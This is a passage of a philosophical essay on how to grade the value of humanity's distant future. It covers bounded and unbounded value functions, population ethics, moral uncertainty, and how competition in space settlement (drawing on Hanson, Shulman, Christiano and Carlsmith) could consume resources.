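Letting bads build up more slowly than goods would not solve her problem. Suppose it takes a million units of bads, rather than 10, to get halfway to the limit. Ten units of suffering would then hardly matter, but a single unit of happiness would outweigh nearly 100,000 units of suffering, which is much worse than the original problem. And if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think more plausible, even smaller quantities of suffering would spoil a utopia. This seems to be the best argument in their essay. It starts from the common intuition that a modest utopia is nearly as good as anything could be, and shows that a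 natural way of spelling it out leads to an obsession with eliminating the last trace of suffering.

Joint aggregation avoids this. The civilization with one bad star has $10^{22} - 1$ stars of net good, which puts it almost at the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is easygoing, but object that it allows absurd jumps. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering are exactly balanced by some larger number of happy galaxies, making the whole no better than extinction. Adding one utopia around one star would turn it into a mostly great future. On a linear view, that addition would also raise the total above zero, but only by a negligible amount.

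Joint views also have trouble with very bad futures. If value has a limit but disvalue doesn't, even a small risk of disaster can outweigh a large chance of a good future. For example, if the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, any chance of it above about 0.01% outweighs an otherwise certain best future, and near-term extinction looks attractive. Limiting disvalue creates the opposite problem. In a world already near the limit, the view would recommend accepting a 50% chance of any amount of further suffering for a 50% chance of enough happiness to make up for the suffering already there.

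So the easygoing views that remain have a low ceiling, apply it to humanity's contribution, and aggregate jointly. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a narrow slice of the possible views. Narrowness by itself is no evidence against a view, since the true theory of any subject is only one of many possible theories. The case against these views rests instead on the objections to them, which are strong. But every rival considered here also has a consequence that most people would immediately reject, so it seems too early to rule out the easygoing views.

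### Value as a product of factors

The functions so far depend only on the quantity of resources used well. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A universe of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the best future because it lacks diversity, and so could a universe of happy, very diverse drones because they lack autonomy.

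If a future scores 0.9 on each of its five factors, on a scale from 0 to 1, the product is $0.9^5$, so the future is worth 59% of the maximum. If one factor drops to 0.1, the average is still 0.74, but the product falls by nearly nine-tenths, to under 7% of the maximum.

In their toy model, each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With $N$ factors, the expected value is $2^{-N}$. For five factors that is about 3% of the maximum, and a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034. They take the 99.9th percentile, at 0.48, as the best feasible future in this model, and about 1.5% of futures reach half of that. Under the stricter definition they use elsewhere, the 99.99th percentile, the best feasible future scores 0.64, and about 0.6% of futures reach half of that. These two shares fall on either side of their 1% threshold for fussiness,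 so whether the model counts as fussy depends on the definition.

The expected value depends heavily on the assumptions. If the five factors rise and fall together, perhaps because wise societies do well at everything, it is one-sixth, or 17%, even though the average score on each factor is unchanged. If each factor falls between 0.8 and 1, it is 59%. Multiplying the factors is also an assumption, and it implies that a future with no diversity at all is worth nothing, however happy its people are. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone whose life is going wonderfully apart from severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of the median life than to the best. The example supports the idea that one flaw can do great damage, but most people wouldn't say that such a life was worth nothing.

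The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, because positive factors can't have a negative product. Critics regard this as a major mistake, since it is easy to imagine a civilization that spreads suffering through space. Allowing negative factors doesn't fix the problem, because two factors of $-0.5$ multiply to $+0.25$, so a future with two moral disasters would count as good. Including futures worse than extinction can make the expected value negative. If one future in ten is worth $-0.5$ and the rest follow the five-factor model, the expected value is about $-2\%$, and giving that civilization more resources may make things worse. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explains that he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or unimportant.

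Another criticism of the model is that it implies fixing one thing adds less value the more fragile the future is. Raising one factor from its average of 0.5 to a perfect 1 doubles the expected value, however many factors there are. With two factors, the expected value rises from 25% to 50%, but with ten it rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. A more fragile future has more room for improvement, but the big gains are in worlds where most things were going to go right anyway.

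### Counting additional lives

Rich descendants may spend their surplus on creating more people, and views in population ethics differ on what that is worth. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and on the average view, it is that sum divided by the number of people. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts value even if the person is glad to be alive. Variable-value views combine the total and the average. One version, from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, multiplies average wellbeing by a concave function of the number of people.

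Suppose 100 people each have a wellbeing of 50, and the descendants can add 10,000 more. The critical level is 20, and the variable-value view multiplies the average by $n/(n+100)$ for a population of $n$.

| View | 100 people at 50 | Add 10,000 at 50 | Add 10,000 at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 | 505,000 | 105,000 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 10.4 |
| Critical level | 3,000 | 303,000 | −97,000 |
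| Variable value | 25 | 49.5 | 10.3 |

When a society uses its resources to add people whose lives are as good as existing ones, value rises linearly with population on the total and critical-level views, approaches a ceiling on the variable-value view and stays constant on the average view. The views disagree more sharply when the new lives are worse. Adding them multiplies the value of the world by 21 on the total view, but makes a good world far worse than an empty one on the critical-level view.

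Under all four functions at the start, the descendants did better than their ancestors by amount. On the average view, they can do worse even by amount. If the population grew 10,000-fold, valued spending per head fell from 5 units to 0.1, so the descendants do worse if wellbeing is proportional to that spending and subsistence alone counts for nothing.

The length of lives also matters on a critical-level view. On the total view, one long life with a wellbeing of 80 is as good as eight short lives with a wellbeing of 10 each. With a critical level of 20, the long life is worth 60 and the eight short lives are worth $-80$ in total. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings could be a disaster on a critical-level view, even though nobody living in it would have reason to complain.

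Ng's version of the variable-value view appeals to anyone who wants an easygoing theory, because adding one utopia to a million galaxies of balanced happiness and suffering hardly changes either the average or the population, so there is no sudden jump in value. But it still has the problem of the aliens. If we count them, our descendants will barely affect the average or the total number of people, and the view becomes nearly linear again. If we leave them out, the view faces the same objection from stochastic dominance.

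### When the judge is unsure

Nobody can be certain which of these functions is right, and a future's grade depends heavily on how the judge handles that uncertainty. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three views, each with a one-third probability. Value is unbounded on the first view, bounded above and below on the second, and bounded only above on the third. On each view, extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. A common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the other two. The worst future scores $-1$ on the first two views and $-10{,}000$ on the third.

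They then compare two options. The safety-focused option offers a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, with 5% each for eutopia and extinction. The upside-focused option offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we treat eutopia as the best future and dystopia as the worst, their figures give:

| | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
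| Unbounded view | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling only | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average of the three | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| Average with the unbounded view multiplied by 10,000 | 167.5 | 1,667.1 |

A plain average makes the upside-focused option worse than extinction by hundreds of times the gap between extinction and the best future. But setting the best future at 1 on every view was arbitrary. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest comparing views in pairs instead. The unbounded and ceiling-only views treat suffering in the same way, so the worst future should presumably be equally bad on both. This requires multiplying every score on the unbounded view by 10,000, which makes the upside-focused option ten times as good as the safe one. They also try a statistical method that gives each view's scores the same spread over a fixed range of outcomes. With this method, the safe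 option scores slightly higher.

They cautiously conclude that unbounded views should count for more when all the options are better than extinction, so a judge in doubt should lean towards fussiness. The pairwise comparison is ingenious, and it usefully makes a utopia around one star worth about the same on all three views (1, 0.8 and 0.8). But it brings back the fanaticism that made people want a ceiling. Suppose a judge is 99% sure of the view with a ceiling and a floor, and gives the unbounded view only 1%. After the multiplication, the unbounded view still outweighs the other by more than 300 to 1. Someone who rejected the linear view because it let tiny probabilities outweigh everything else is unlikely to accept a method that lets a tiny probability of the linear view do the same.

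### Is our universe too small to matter?

In 2014, Wei Dai asked whether the potential waste in our universe is too small to care about. People once thought that the universe might support an unlimited amount of computation, and so an unlimited number of lives. The best guess now is that both are finite. Dai argues that a total utilitarian should perhaps have traded away her interest in this finite amount, though it might seem obvious that she should simply care about whatever there is.

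Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed thinking of a person's moral uncertainty as a parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. Suppose two delegates each control half of a person's efforts. One is a total utilitarian. The other cares about people alive today and is indifferent to the size of the universe. They think the universe is equally likely to be able to hold 100 units of value or a billion. The utilitarian offers to give up her half if the universe is small, in return for an extra tenth of the person's efforts if it is vast. Both should accept this trade, because the utilitarian would lose 50 units in the small universe but gain 100 million in the vast one, and the other delegate would gain half of the person's efforts in the small universe but lose a tenth in the vast one.

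Then they learn that the universe is small. If the deal binds them, the utilitarian has no say over what happens in it, and the person should stop worrying about how much of the universe goes to waste. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a similar reason to doubt their own conclusion about moral uncertainty: before knowing what the world is like, someone with an unbounded view would want most of their influence in worlds with more value to win, so unbounded views should have very little influence in this one.

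The obvious reply is that nobody made the deal. It would have been a good one, but we don't ordinarily make people pay for good bets they never placed. Some decision theorists think a rational agent should act as if she had made the agreements she would have wanted to make before she knew her situation. Even on their view, it isn't clear how much ignorance the bargainers should start from, and the terms depend entirely on that. The parliament also doesn't yet know how large the universe is. If there is still some chance that it is vast, the utilitarian should keep enough influence to take advantage of that, and a sensible deal would wait until the size is known.

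In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai restates the argument but grants that a total utilitarian may not accept it, then suggests looking for sources of value much greater than anything our universe could hold. He still seems to find the argument somewhat appealing. In a comment on *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, he says that when he reads bad news, he often consoles himself that at least we don't live in a much bigger or richer universe.

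Accepting the deal would change which grade counts for the descendants. A judge who is uncertain between the linear function and the bounded one would grade them at 1% on the first and 99% on the second. Under the deal, the linear function loses its influence in a universe of this size, so she should use the 99%. In a vast universe, she would have to give the linear function more weight than she started with, and the same spending habits would look like a disaster.

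## What descendants could have done: competition and feasible benchmarks

The descendants' grade of 1% treats their rivals' behavior as fixed. But in the constant-population version of the example, nearly all of the 900,000 units they needed for subsistence went to holding off rivals, who were other descendants and could have behaved differently.

What the descendants "could have achieved" therefore has at least three meanings. It can mean what physics allows, which is the full million units if we ignore the little that keeps people alive. It can mean what each of them could have done alone without losing her place to a rival, which comes to 100,000 units in total. Or it can mean what all of them could have done by agreement. Suppose a disarmament treaty would have required inspectors and police costing 400,000 units, leaving 600,000 for valued ends. If value is linear, the 1,000 units they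 actually spent earn these grades:

| What they could have done | Most they could spend on valued ends | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever physics allows | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Whatever all could do by agreement | 600,000 | 0.17% |
| Whatever each could do alone | 100,000 | 1% |
| Whatever each could do alone, with fiercer rivals | 1,000 | 100% |

In the last row, everyone has to match larger arsenals, so subsistence rises to 999,000 units. The descendants now get a perfect mark because they spend their whole surplus on valued ends, but the world is no better than before. A judge should take the rivals as given when asking whether any one descendant wasted her chances, but not when asking how much was lost to the rivalry.

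Moorhouse and MacAskill's best feasible future, which only about one future in ten thousand equals or beats, doesn't exactly match any of these rows. It includes a treaty only if one is likely enough. If the chance of worldwide disarmament were below one in ten thousand, their benchmark would leave it out.

*Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument by Armstrong and Sandberg that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe to every reachable galaxy, and that each probe could copy itself and send probes to every star in its galaxy. If they are right, it is physically possible to settle the universe while using up little of it, which would leave nearly everything for valued ends, although a race between settlers could use up far more.

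### A frontier where colonists burn resources for speed

Hanson predicts that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence because he expects population to outgrow the economy. His *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes another way this could happen, in which colonists use up their resources to travel faster.

Hanson's colonists live a million years from now, at the outer edge of a wave of settlement. Nothing travels faster than light. Everyone has roughly the same technology, which has almost stopped improving. Useful resources lie in "oases", such as stars, with nearly empty space between them. A colony starts from a seed, perhaps as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. The seed turns the oasis into factories and launchers, then sends out new seeds, using up resources that nobody can quickly reuse. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that these assumptions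 apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He is not confident that the model will come true, but offers it as a baseline for comparison.

Suppose the colonists differ in how much they spend on things other than expansion. A colony that keeps some of its resources for art will launch fewer or slower seeds, and other colonies will reach the next oases first. After enough generations, none of its descendants will be near the edge. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), this result depends on the absence of enforceable property rights in unclaimed oases. With such rights, a slow colonist could keep her claim to a distant star without racing to it.

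Frontier colonists therefore spend very little on luxuries. They make each colony grow as fast as possible, whatever state they leave it in, and take such risks with their seeds that on average only one survives to found a new colony. Hanson compares their lives to those of most wild plants and animals and most people in history, but thinks they could still find value and happiness. Colonists who fall behind take even bigger risks to catch up. If everyone did this, the wave would leave behind wrecked seeds, abandoned colonies and oases stripped of their best resources.

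Hanson thinks the colonists have only a limited period in which they could agree to slow down. While the region around Earth is still growing richer and more inventive, it can send stronger forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth there slows, later expeditions will be no better equipped than the rule-breakers they chase, and will start behind them. Distance also weakens threats, because a target can move unpredictably before a weapon arrives. Once enough colonists with different aims are far away and moving fast, nobody behind them can control them.

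This is an extreme case of the last row of the table. A frontier colonist spends almost nothing on valued ends, but if she spent more, others would overtake her. She does about as well as she can on her own, but the resulting future looks terrible compared with what people could have agreed on before the expansion began.

Even in Hanson's model, surplus can survive behind the frontier. A lineage can occasionally divert a tiny fraction of resources from oases that are far behind and still stay competitive for a long time. A few colonists could then stop competing, stay where they are and repopulate the area. They would be fairly safe, because conquering even a moderately developed oasis wouldn't be worth the effort. Competition selects only weakly against staying behind, so Hanson expects the habits of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary; they might build concert halls or stockpile gravel.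 He neither praises nor condemns this future, and says his attitude to it must depend on the other realistic options.

Selection has much less opportunity to reward wasteful speed when settlement takes few generations. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in one voyage, so his colonists make short hops over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with long-range settlement, which uses limited resources and involves few generations. The paper also notes that this long-range model isn't optimised for speed, so competition within a civilization might lead it to choose a different strategy.

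Hanson argues more generally in *Long Views Are Competitive* that the further ahead someone plans, the more competition limits what she can pursue. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and meals and betray her friends, but if she cares about the next ten years, she needs a job and probably her friends. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will almost certainly survive the year, but may not survive several decades. Hanson complains that people who claim to care about the distant future mostly debate what they want, and assume that someone will be able to overrule competition.

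A commenter on that essay replied that competition between states could keep people above subsistence, because a state that limited births would have spare resources and could use them to defeat states that had none. That is plausible, but whatever a state must spend to win wars counts as subsistence.

### Expanding first and spending later

Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy people, can expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts. The Eudaimonians spread at nearly maximum speed to the most distant reachable galaxies, and only then turn their resources to welfare.

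For this to work, carrying their values with them must not slow them down much. Shulman expects the fastest settlers to be self-replicating probes run by AI. Each probe needs software, star maps and a huge library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to produce happy lives at the end might add one part in a billion to that. The probe could even carry just an order to obey later messages from home. Fuel, engines and machinery may weigh vastly more than data storage, so the extra instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

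$$10^{10} \times 10^{-12} = 0.01 \text{ light-years}.$$

At close to the speed of light, that is a delay of less than four days. A meteorite or a slightly longer gap between two stars would matter far more.

Even a handicap this small would be decisive if the race went on long enough. Over a trillion trillion light-years, a difference of one part in a trillion becomes a gap of a trillion light-years, and the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take nearly everything. But because the universe is expanding, probes could reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years, so the race would end before selection could act on such a small difference.

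Expanding faster might also require wasting resources. Locusts behind the frontier might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes to advise the leaders on how to go very slightly faster. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would copy such tactics when the gain in speed was noticeable, because capturing more galaxies would leave more for welfare in the end. But they would have less reason to burn resources as unclaimed space ran out, and no reason to burn the last systems they settled.

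Hanson accepted much of this in a comment. He agreed that a group that controls a large part of the frontier at the start can control a large part of whatever remains unburned at the end, but it has to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis only once that oasis is too far behind to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This answers the worry about temptation well, but it doesn't settle how much the race will burn. If the race burns 99% of all resources, a group that controls half of what remains has only 0.5% of what physics allowed.

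Another commenter worried that copying errors might produce a few probes that lacked the instructions about happiness, expanded slightly faster and took over. Shulman thinks this is much less likely for machines than for animals, because a computer can compare several copies of its instructions and correct the errors. The commenter also doubted that anyone would spend resources to include such instructions. Shulman pointed out that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that few people would rally behind a plan to spread replicators for their own sake.

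Defence was a further concern. If protecting a star system takes a lot of resources, settlers will have to keep putting everything into weapons after the race, and the promised welfare will never arrive. Shulman responded that the distances between stars are very large. He conceded that military needs could ruin very slow plans, such as using a system's energy over trillions of years to get more computation from it in a colder universe. Settlers under threat could still use the energy quickly, but they would get less from it.

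### Selection for patience

The Eudaimonians have to wait a very long time. Christiano (2013) argues in *Why might the future be good?* that competition rewards this kind of patience.

Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both have reason to survive, gather resources and defend them. If the altruist spent everything on happiness today, her rival would take the rest of the universe, so she competes now and spends later. Competition therefore gives selfish people no special advantage over altruists, but it does favor people who care about the distant future. If two investors start with equal wealth and earn 2% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half the return, the first will be about 19,000 times as rich as the second after a thousand years.

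History seems to be evidence against this, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals don't work backwards from distant goals, so the ones that multiplied were those whose short-range drives happened to have that effect. The second is that humans can't copy their values reliably. Children often disagree with their parents, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff from the general population, whose values slowly replace the founder's. If future agents could plan over very long periods and create successors who shared their values, both obstacles would disappear.

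But patience doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A Locust can be as patient as a Eudaimonian, and an investor who reinvests forever never spends anything on happy lives. Christiano's argument therefore also depends on his claim that people's long-term preferences are largely altruistic, and on patient people eventually ceasing to save. Shulman's limit on reachable space helps with the second condition, because one of the main reasons to wait disappears once nobody can claim more galaxies.

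A commenter asked why patient planners should be expected to survive competition. Christiano replied that a competitor who can't reason about the future looks weak in the long run, unless it wins an irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. That is a large exception, because a patient agent can benefit from its long-term plans only if it survives until then. Christiano also granted that values could change in important ways during a transition to intelligent machines. He thought people would more likely than not handle this, but put the chance below 90%. The commenter then argued more specifically that agents with stable values and long-term plans, at least in the forms humans could build soon enough, may be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if they could last in a world without competitors.

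### Races that agreement can end, and rivals it can't satisfy

Carlsmith thinks discussions of competition often confuse two problems. The first is a negative-sum race, in which everyone ends up worse off than under some available alternative. The second, harder problem is that good values may be at a disadvantage because of their content, even if nobody makes a mistake that all sides regret.

Suppose two civilizations hold 500 galaxies each, and a race between them would use up 400 on each side. Both want galaxies for something other than racing, so any agreement that leaves each with more than 100 is better for both than racing. The only difficulty is reaching an agreement and trusting the other side to keep it, which may be very hard in practice. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic, though, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

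The harder case depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and so have no inherent disadvantage. This is plausible when the rival wants resources for some further purpose, even one as pointless as making paperclips. A paperclip maker loses potential paperclips whenever a galaxy burns, so it would welcome a deal to stop the burning. Locusts wouldn't, because if burning a galaxy gets them to the next one 1% sooner, they have no reason to preserve it. They might accept a border that saved them from a damaging war, but they would still burn everything on their side of it.

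Shulman and Carlsmith disagree partly about how large the Locusts' advantage would be. Carlsmith's example of a 1% speed advantage would give them a lead of 100 million light-years over a distance of 10 billion light-years. This is ten billion times the lead Shulman expected them to gain by leaving out instructions about welfare. The 1% is an illustration, and Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics of settling space. The Eudaimonians could also match the Locusts' speed by burning galaxies themselves, but they would lose resources they were racing for, a loss that wouldn't matter to the Locusts.

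Good values could be a handicap for other reasons too. People who hold them may refuse to lie or steal, or may have to protect fragile human bodies. The most productive economy might depend on exploiting workers who suffer, and a rival might not mind doing that. A rival that doesn't care whether its successors share its values can also skip the work of making sure they do.

A questioner at Carlsmith's talk objected that many of these handicaps could affect bad values just as easily, since a tyrant might also have rules he won't break. Carlsmith conceded that it was easy to find a rival with an advantage because he could pick from all possible value systems. Perhaps no real process would ever produce Locusts. He still sees some pressure in that direction, because agents who come to value growth or power for its own sake may compete slightly better than agents who value it as a means.

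If nobody can make a deal with Locusts, everyone else could still agree to prevent them. In the ForeCast podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith suggests that this may be possible while Locusts don't yet exist or have very little power. The problem would then be much like an ordinary negative-sum race, which the parties can end by agreement. But the agreement might have to restrict reproduction, the settlement of space or the creation of certain kinds of agents, and he finds that prospect disturbing. Some pessimists think that selection happens at so many levels that only total control could stop it. Carlsmith replies that people may need to limit only a few kinds of competition, as they already do in a market economy.

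Restraint at home also wouldn't protect a civilization from Locusts that evolved elsewhere. Carlsmith agrees that a civilization that met fully grown Locusts would probably lose or get trapped in an arms race, but he guesses that life is too rare for this to happen.

### Is it easier to defend than to attack in space?

If settlers can easily hold what they have reached, a few Locusts may not matter much. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space. Star systems are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach, so whoever arrives first could devote a small fraction of its resources to defence and be safe from anyone unwilling to commit far more. The commenter concluded that leaving Locusts completely unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%.

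That figure leaves out the race for unclaimed space. Suppose Locusts and Eudaimonians start out equal and each reach half the galaxies. The Eudaimonians keep their half if defence has the advantage and lose everything if it doesn't, so on average they hold 40% of the total, an expected loss of 60%. The commenter's 20% loss requires the Locusts to start with so little that they would reach almost no galaxies first.

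Settlers who are safe from conquest may still be destroyed. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis with few resources, even if nobody could gain from invading it. The commenter who favoured defence mentioned that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge. Another danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. The same commenter thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that someone could trigger it. Rivals who want resources have little reason to trigger it, but one group with unusual aims might be enough.

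Carlsmith reasonably finds it remarkable that people are so confident about how wars in space would go, since nobody has ever fought one. Published opinion is divided. Torres argued in Nautilus that settling space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replied that his picture of a violent, lawless cosmos was largely flawed.

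### Three conditions that could stop competitive pressure

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had the chance to decide this for humanity.

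People today seem to have more choice, and Assadi suggests that rapid technological change may be part of the reason. Selection doesn't have time to spread the practices best suited to one level of technology before the next arrives, but it will if technology eventually stops improving.

Three conditions could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government ($G$), strong coordination among independent powers ($C$), or a strong defensive advantage ($D$). If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, then

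$$P(\text{evolutionary}) \geq P(\text{no } G) \times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G \text{ or } C).$$

Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at no less than 12.5%. To get the minimum down to 1%, they would have to give each condition about a 79% chance. These figures assume that humanity survives. They are minimums because a world government, for example, might exist and still fail to restrain competition.

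A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would have to last. Even a million years of rule would cover only a tiny fraction of the time left to life on Earth. A world government might also become a tyranny, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with.

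Independent powers can sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They monitored and enforced the system themselves.

Rival states have a harder time. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and consider giving it 60% of the disputed resources to avoid one. The weaker country has no guarantee that its rival, strengthened by the deal, won't demand more later. Assadi mentions possible remedies, such as large deposits that a country loses if it breaks a treaty, or jointly built machines that enforce it. But each side would have to trust the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that looked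 honest but secretly cheated on a fictional disarmament treaty. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

A strong defensive advantage would remove the need for agreement, because people could ignore their rivals without losing control of their own future. The sea protected some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, from farmers until ships could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can pass between them, so whoever holds a group by then will be safe from everyone outside it. Assadi adds that this helps only if people are willing to give up consumption now for benefits in the very distant future.

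### When low spending is a choice

In the table's example, the descendants had a million units and did not spend 999,000 of them on valued ends. Of those 999,000 units, 99,000 were surplus, which by definition the descendants could have spent on valued ends without losing ground to anyone. Not doing so was therefore a choice on every benchmark.

Another 500,000 units went to weapons that a treaty would have made unnecessary. No descendant could safely have given up her weapons alone, but all of them together could have if they had some way to detect and punish cheating. If they had the means and didn't use them, they made a collective choice, although no individual could have changed the result. The remaining 400,000 units would have gone to inspectors and police even under the treaty, and only people who trusted one another completely could have spent them on something better.

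If some rivals are Locusts, a treaty won't free the 500,000 units, and the others must keep their weapons. But an earlier generation may have been able to stop the Locusts from arising. In Hanson's model, that opportunity lasts only while those near Earth can still overtake anyone who leaves. People living then can choose how much competition there will be, but colonists born at the frontier hundreds of thousands of years later must compete or disappear.

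Low spending can also be temporary. Halfway through the race, the Eudaimonians spend as little on valued ends as the Locusts do, so an observer who measured only spending couldn't tell them apart. But the Eudaimonians are saving for a time when they can do much more good. If they are still saving after every galaxy has been claimed and rivals are no longer a threat, nobody is forcing them to.

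## Which uses of surplus count as valuable

We have assumed in the running example that the descendants waste 99,000 of their 100,000 surplus units, but they might disagree. Suppose all 99,000 units go to a contest. Every ten years, thousands of teams tow asteroids into orbit around the same star and grind them into spheres. Officials measure each sphere to within the width of an atom, declare the team with the roundest one the winner, and melt down all the spheres. The descendants write songs about famous spheres, and most of them would rather win the contest than live another hundred years. We would probably find this funny and then rather sad.

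The contest doesn't help anyone survive or hold off a rival, so it isn't subsistence spending. Whether it counts as a valued end depends on the judge's standard, which could be the one we hold now, the one we would hold after careful reflection, the descendants' own, or one that is correct regardless of what anyone thinks. The grades below assume that value is linear and that everyone approves of the other 1,000 units.

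| Standard | Value of the contest | Share of the achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Ours now, looking at the spheres | Nothing | 1% |
| Ours now, looking at the people | A tenth as good per unit as the best alternative | 10.9% |
| Ours after reflection | Depends on how we reflect | 1% to 100% |
| The descendants' own | As good as anything else | 100% |
| Independent of everyone | A 20% chance that it is as good as anything else, otherwise nothing | 20.8% on average |

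### Our own standard, now and after reflection

A judge who looks only at the spheres will give the descendants 1%, but if she looks at the people, she may notice friendship, skill and excitement, which most of us already value. Few people would call football worthless, even though fans don't think it matters in itself whether a ball crosses a line. A stronger objection is that the contest uses so many resources. If the descendants could have had as much fun grinding pebbles, nearly all of the 99,000 units only made the rocks bigger.

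Our present standard also depends on when we were born. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites international surveys in which values differ between generations and are closely linked to economic security and stable institutions. It also cites Inglehart's argument that early experiences shape people's core values, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. People who grow up with thousands of times our resources will probably value different things. A judge who marks them down merely for having different values from ours should accept that a medieval monk could mark us down for the same reason.

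Reflection is supposed to remove some of this bias. Theorists in many fields appeal to idealized preferences, roughly the ones a person would have with full information, rational reflection, no pressure and enough time. But *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences (preferences about preferences), so someone has to decide which kind of reflection counts.

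Suppose one judge thinks nobody can understand the contest from outside, so she joins a team for ten years and comes to love it. She now gives the descendants 100%. Another judge thinks ten years among enthusiasts would bias anyone, so he studies the contest from a distance and still gives them 1%. The two may agree on every fact about spheres but disagree about whether her ten years taught her something about the contest or only changed her.

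Her reasons may help. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), models that represent values only as preferences are poor at distinguishing genuine progress from arbitrary change, because they leave out the reasoning behind people's values. If she can say only that she now wants very round rocks, the other judge has little reason to change his grade. But she might say that years of patient work on one object brought her closer to her teammates than she had ever been to anyone. He could then ask whether that is true and whether a choir would have done as well.

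In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano offers another way to decide which values to trust. He accepts that all his values depend on accidents, but he is more willing to keep those that depend on his biology than those that depend on his childhood, and least willing to keep any that depend on his current blood sugar. By this rule, a judge should trust her love of company and excitement, which nearly all humans share, more than her feeling that spheres are silly, which may come from growing up where nobody made them.

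### The descendants' own standard and an independent one

Judging descendants by their own standard gives a high grade to any society that does what it wants, though the standard seems respectful because the surplus and the lives are theirs. Even Locusts, which in Carlsmith's example would burn whole galaxies to travel slightly faster, would get a perfect grade.

How the descendants came to love the contest also matters. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying preferences isn't a neutral goal, because it favours existing endowments, the institutions that shape people's choices, and adaptive preferences, which people have adjusted to fit what they can get. If the guild that sells grinding machines also runs the schools, it can teach children to love spheres and so raise the grade that its customers will give their society.

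The same thing could happen without a guild. *Constructive Alignment* notes that acting on a preference can change it, most often when the preference is weak or uncertain. Perhaps someone ground the first asteroid into a sphere on a whim, and centuries of practice turned that whim into a strong preference. Some descendants may also wish they cared less about spheres, as a smoker may wish he didn't want a cigarette. A judge who wants to use the descendants' standard has to decide which of their preferences to count, just as she did with ours.

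An independent standard would allow everyone to be wrong. We might be missing something wonderful about roundness, or the descendants might be devoting their lives to nothing. But a judge can't consult such a standard directly. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes this point about AI, which in practice people could align only with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself. The judge who gives the contest a 20% chance of being as good as anything else gets an average grade of

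$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 20.8\%.$$

The 20% comes from her own reflection, so this is the reflective standard with an allowance for error. It seems to be the best available standard because it treats the descendants' enthusiasm as evidence but not proof.

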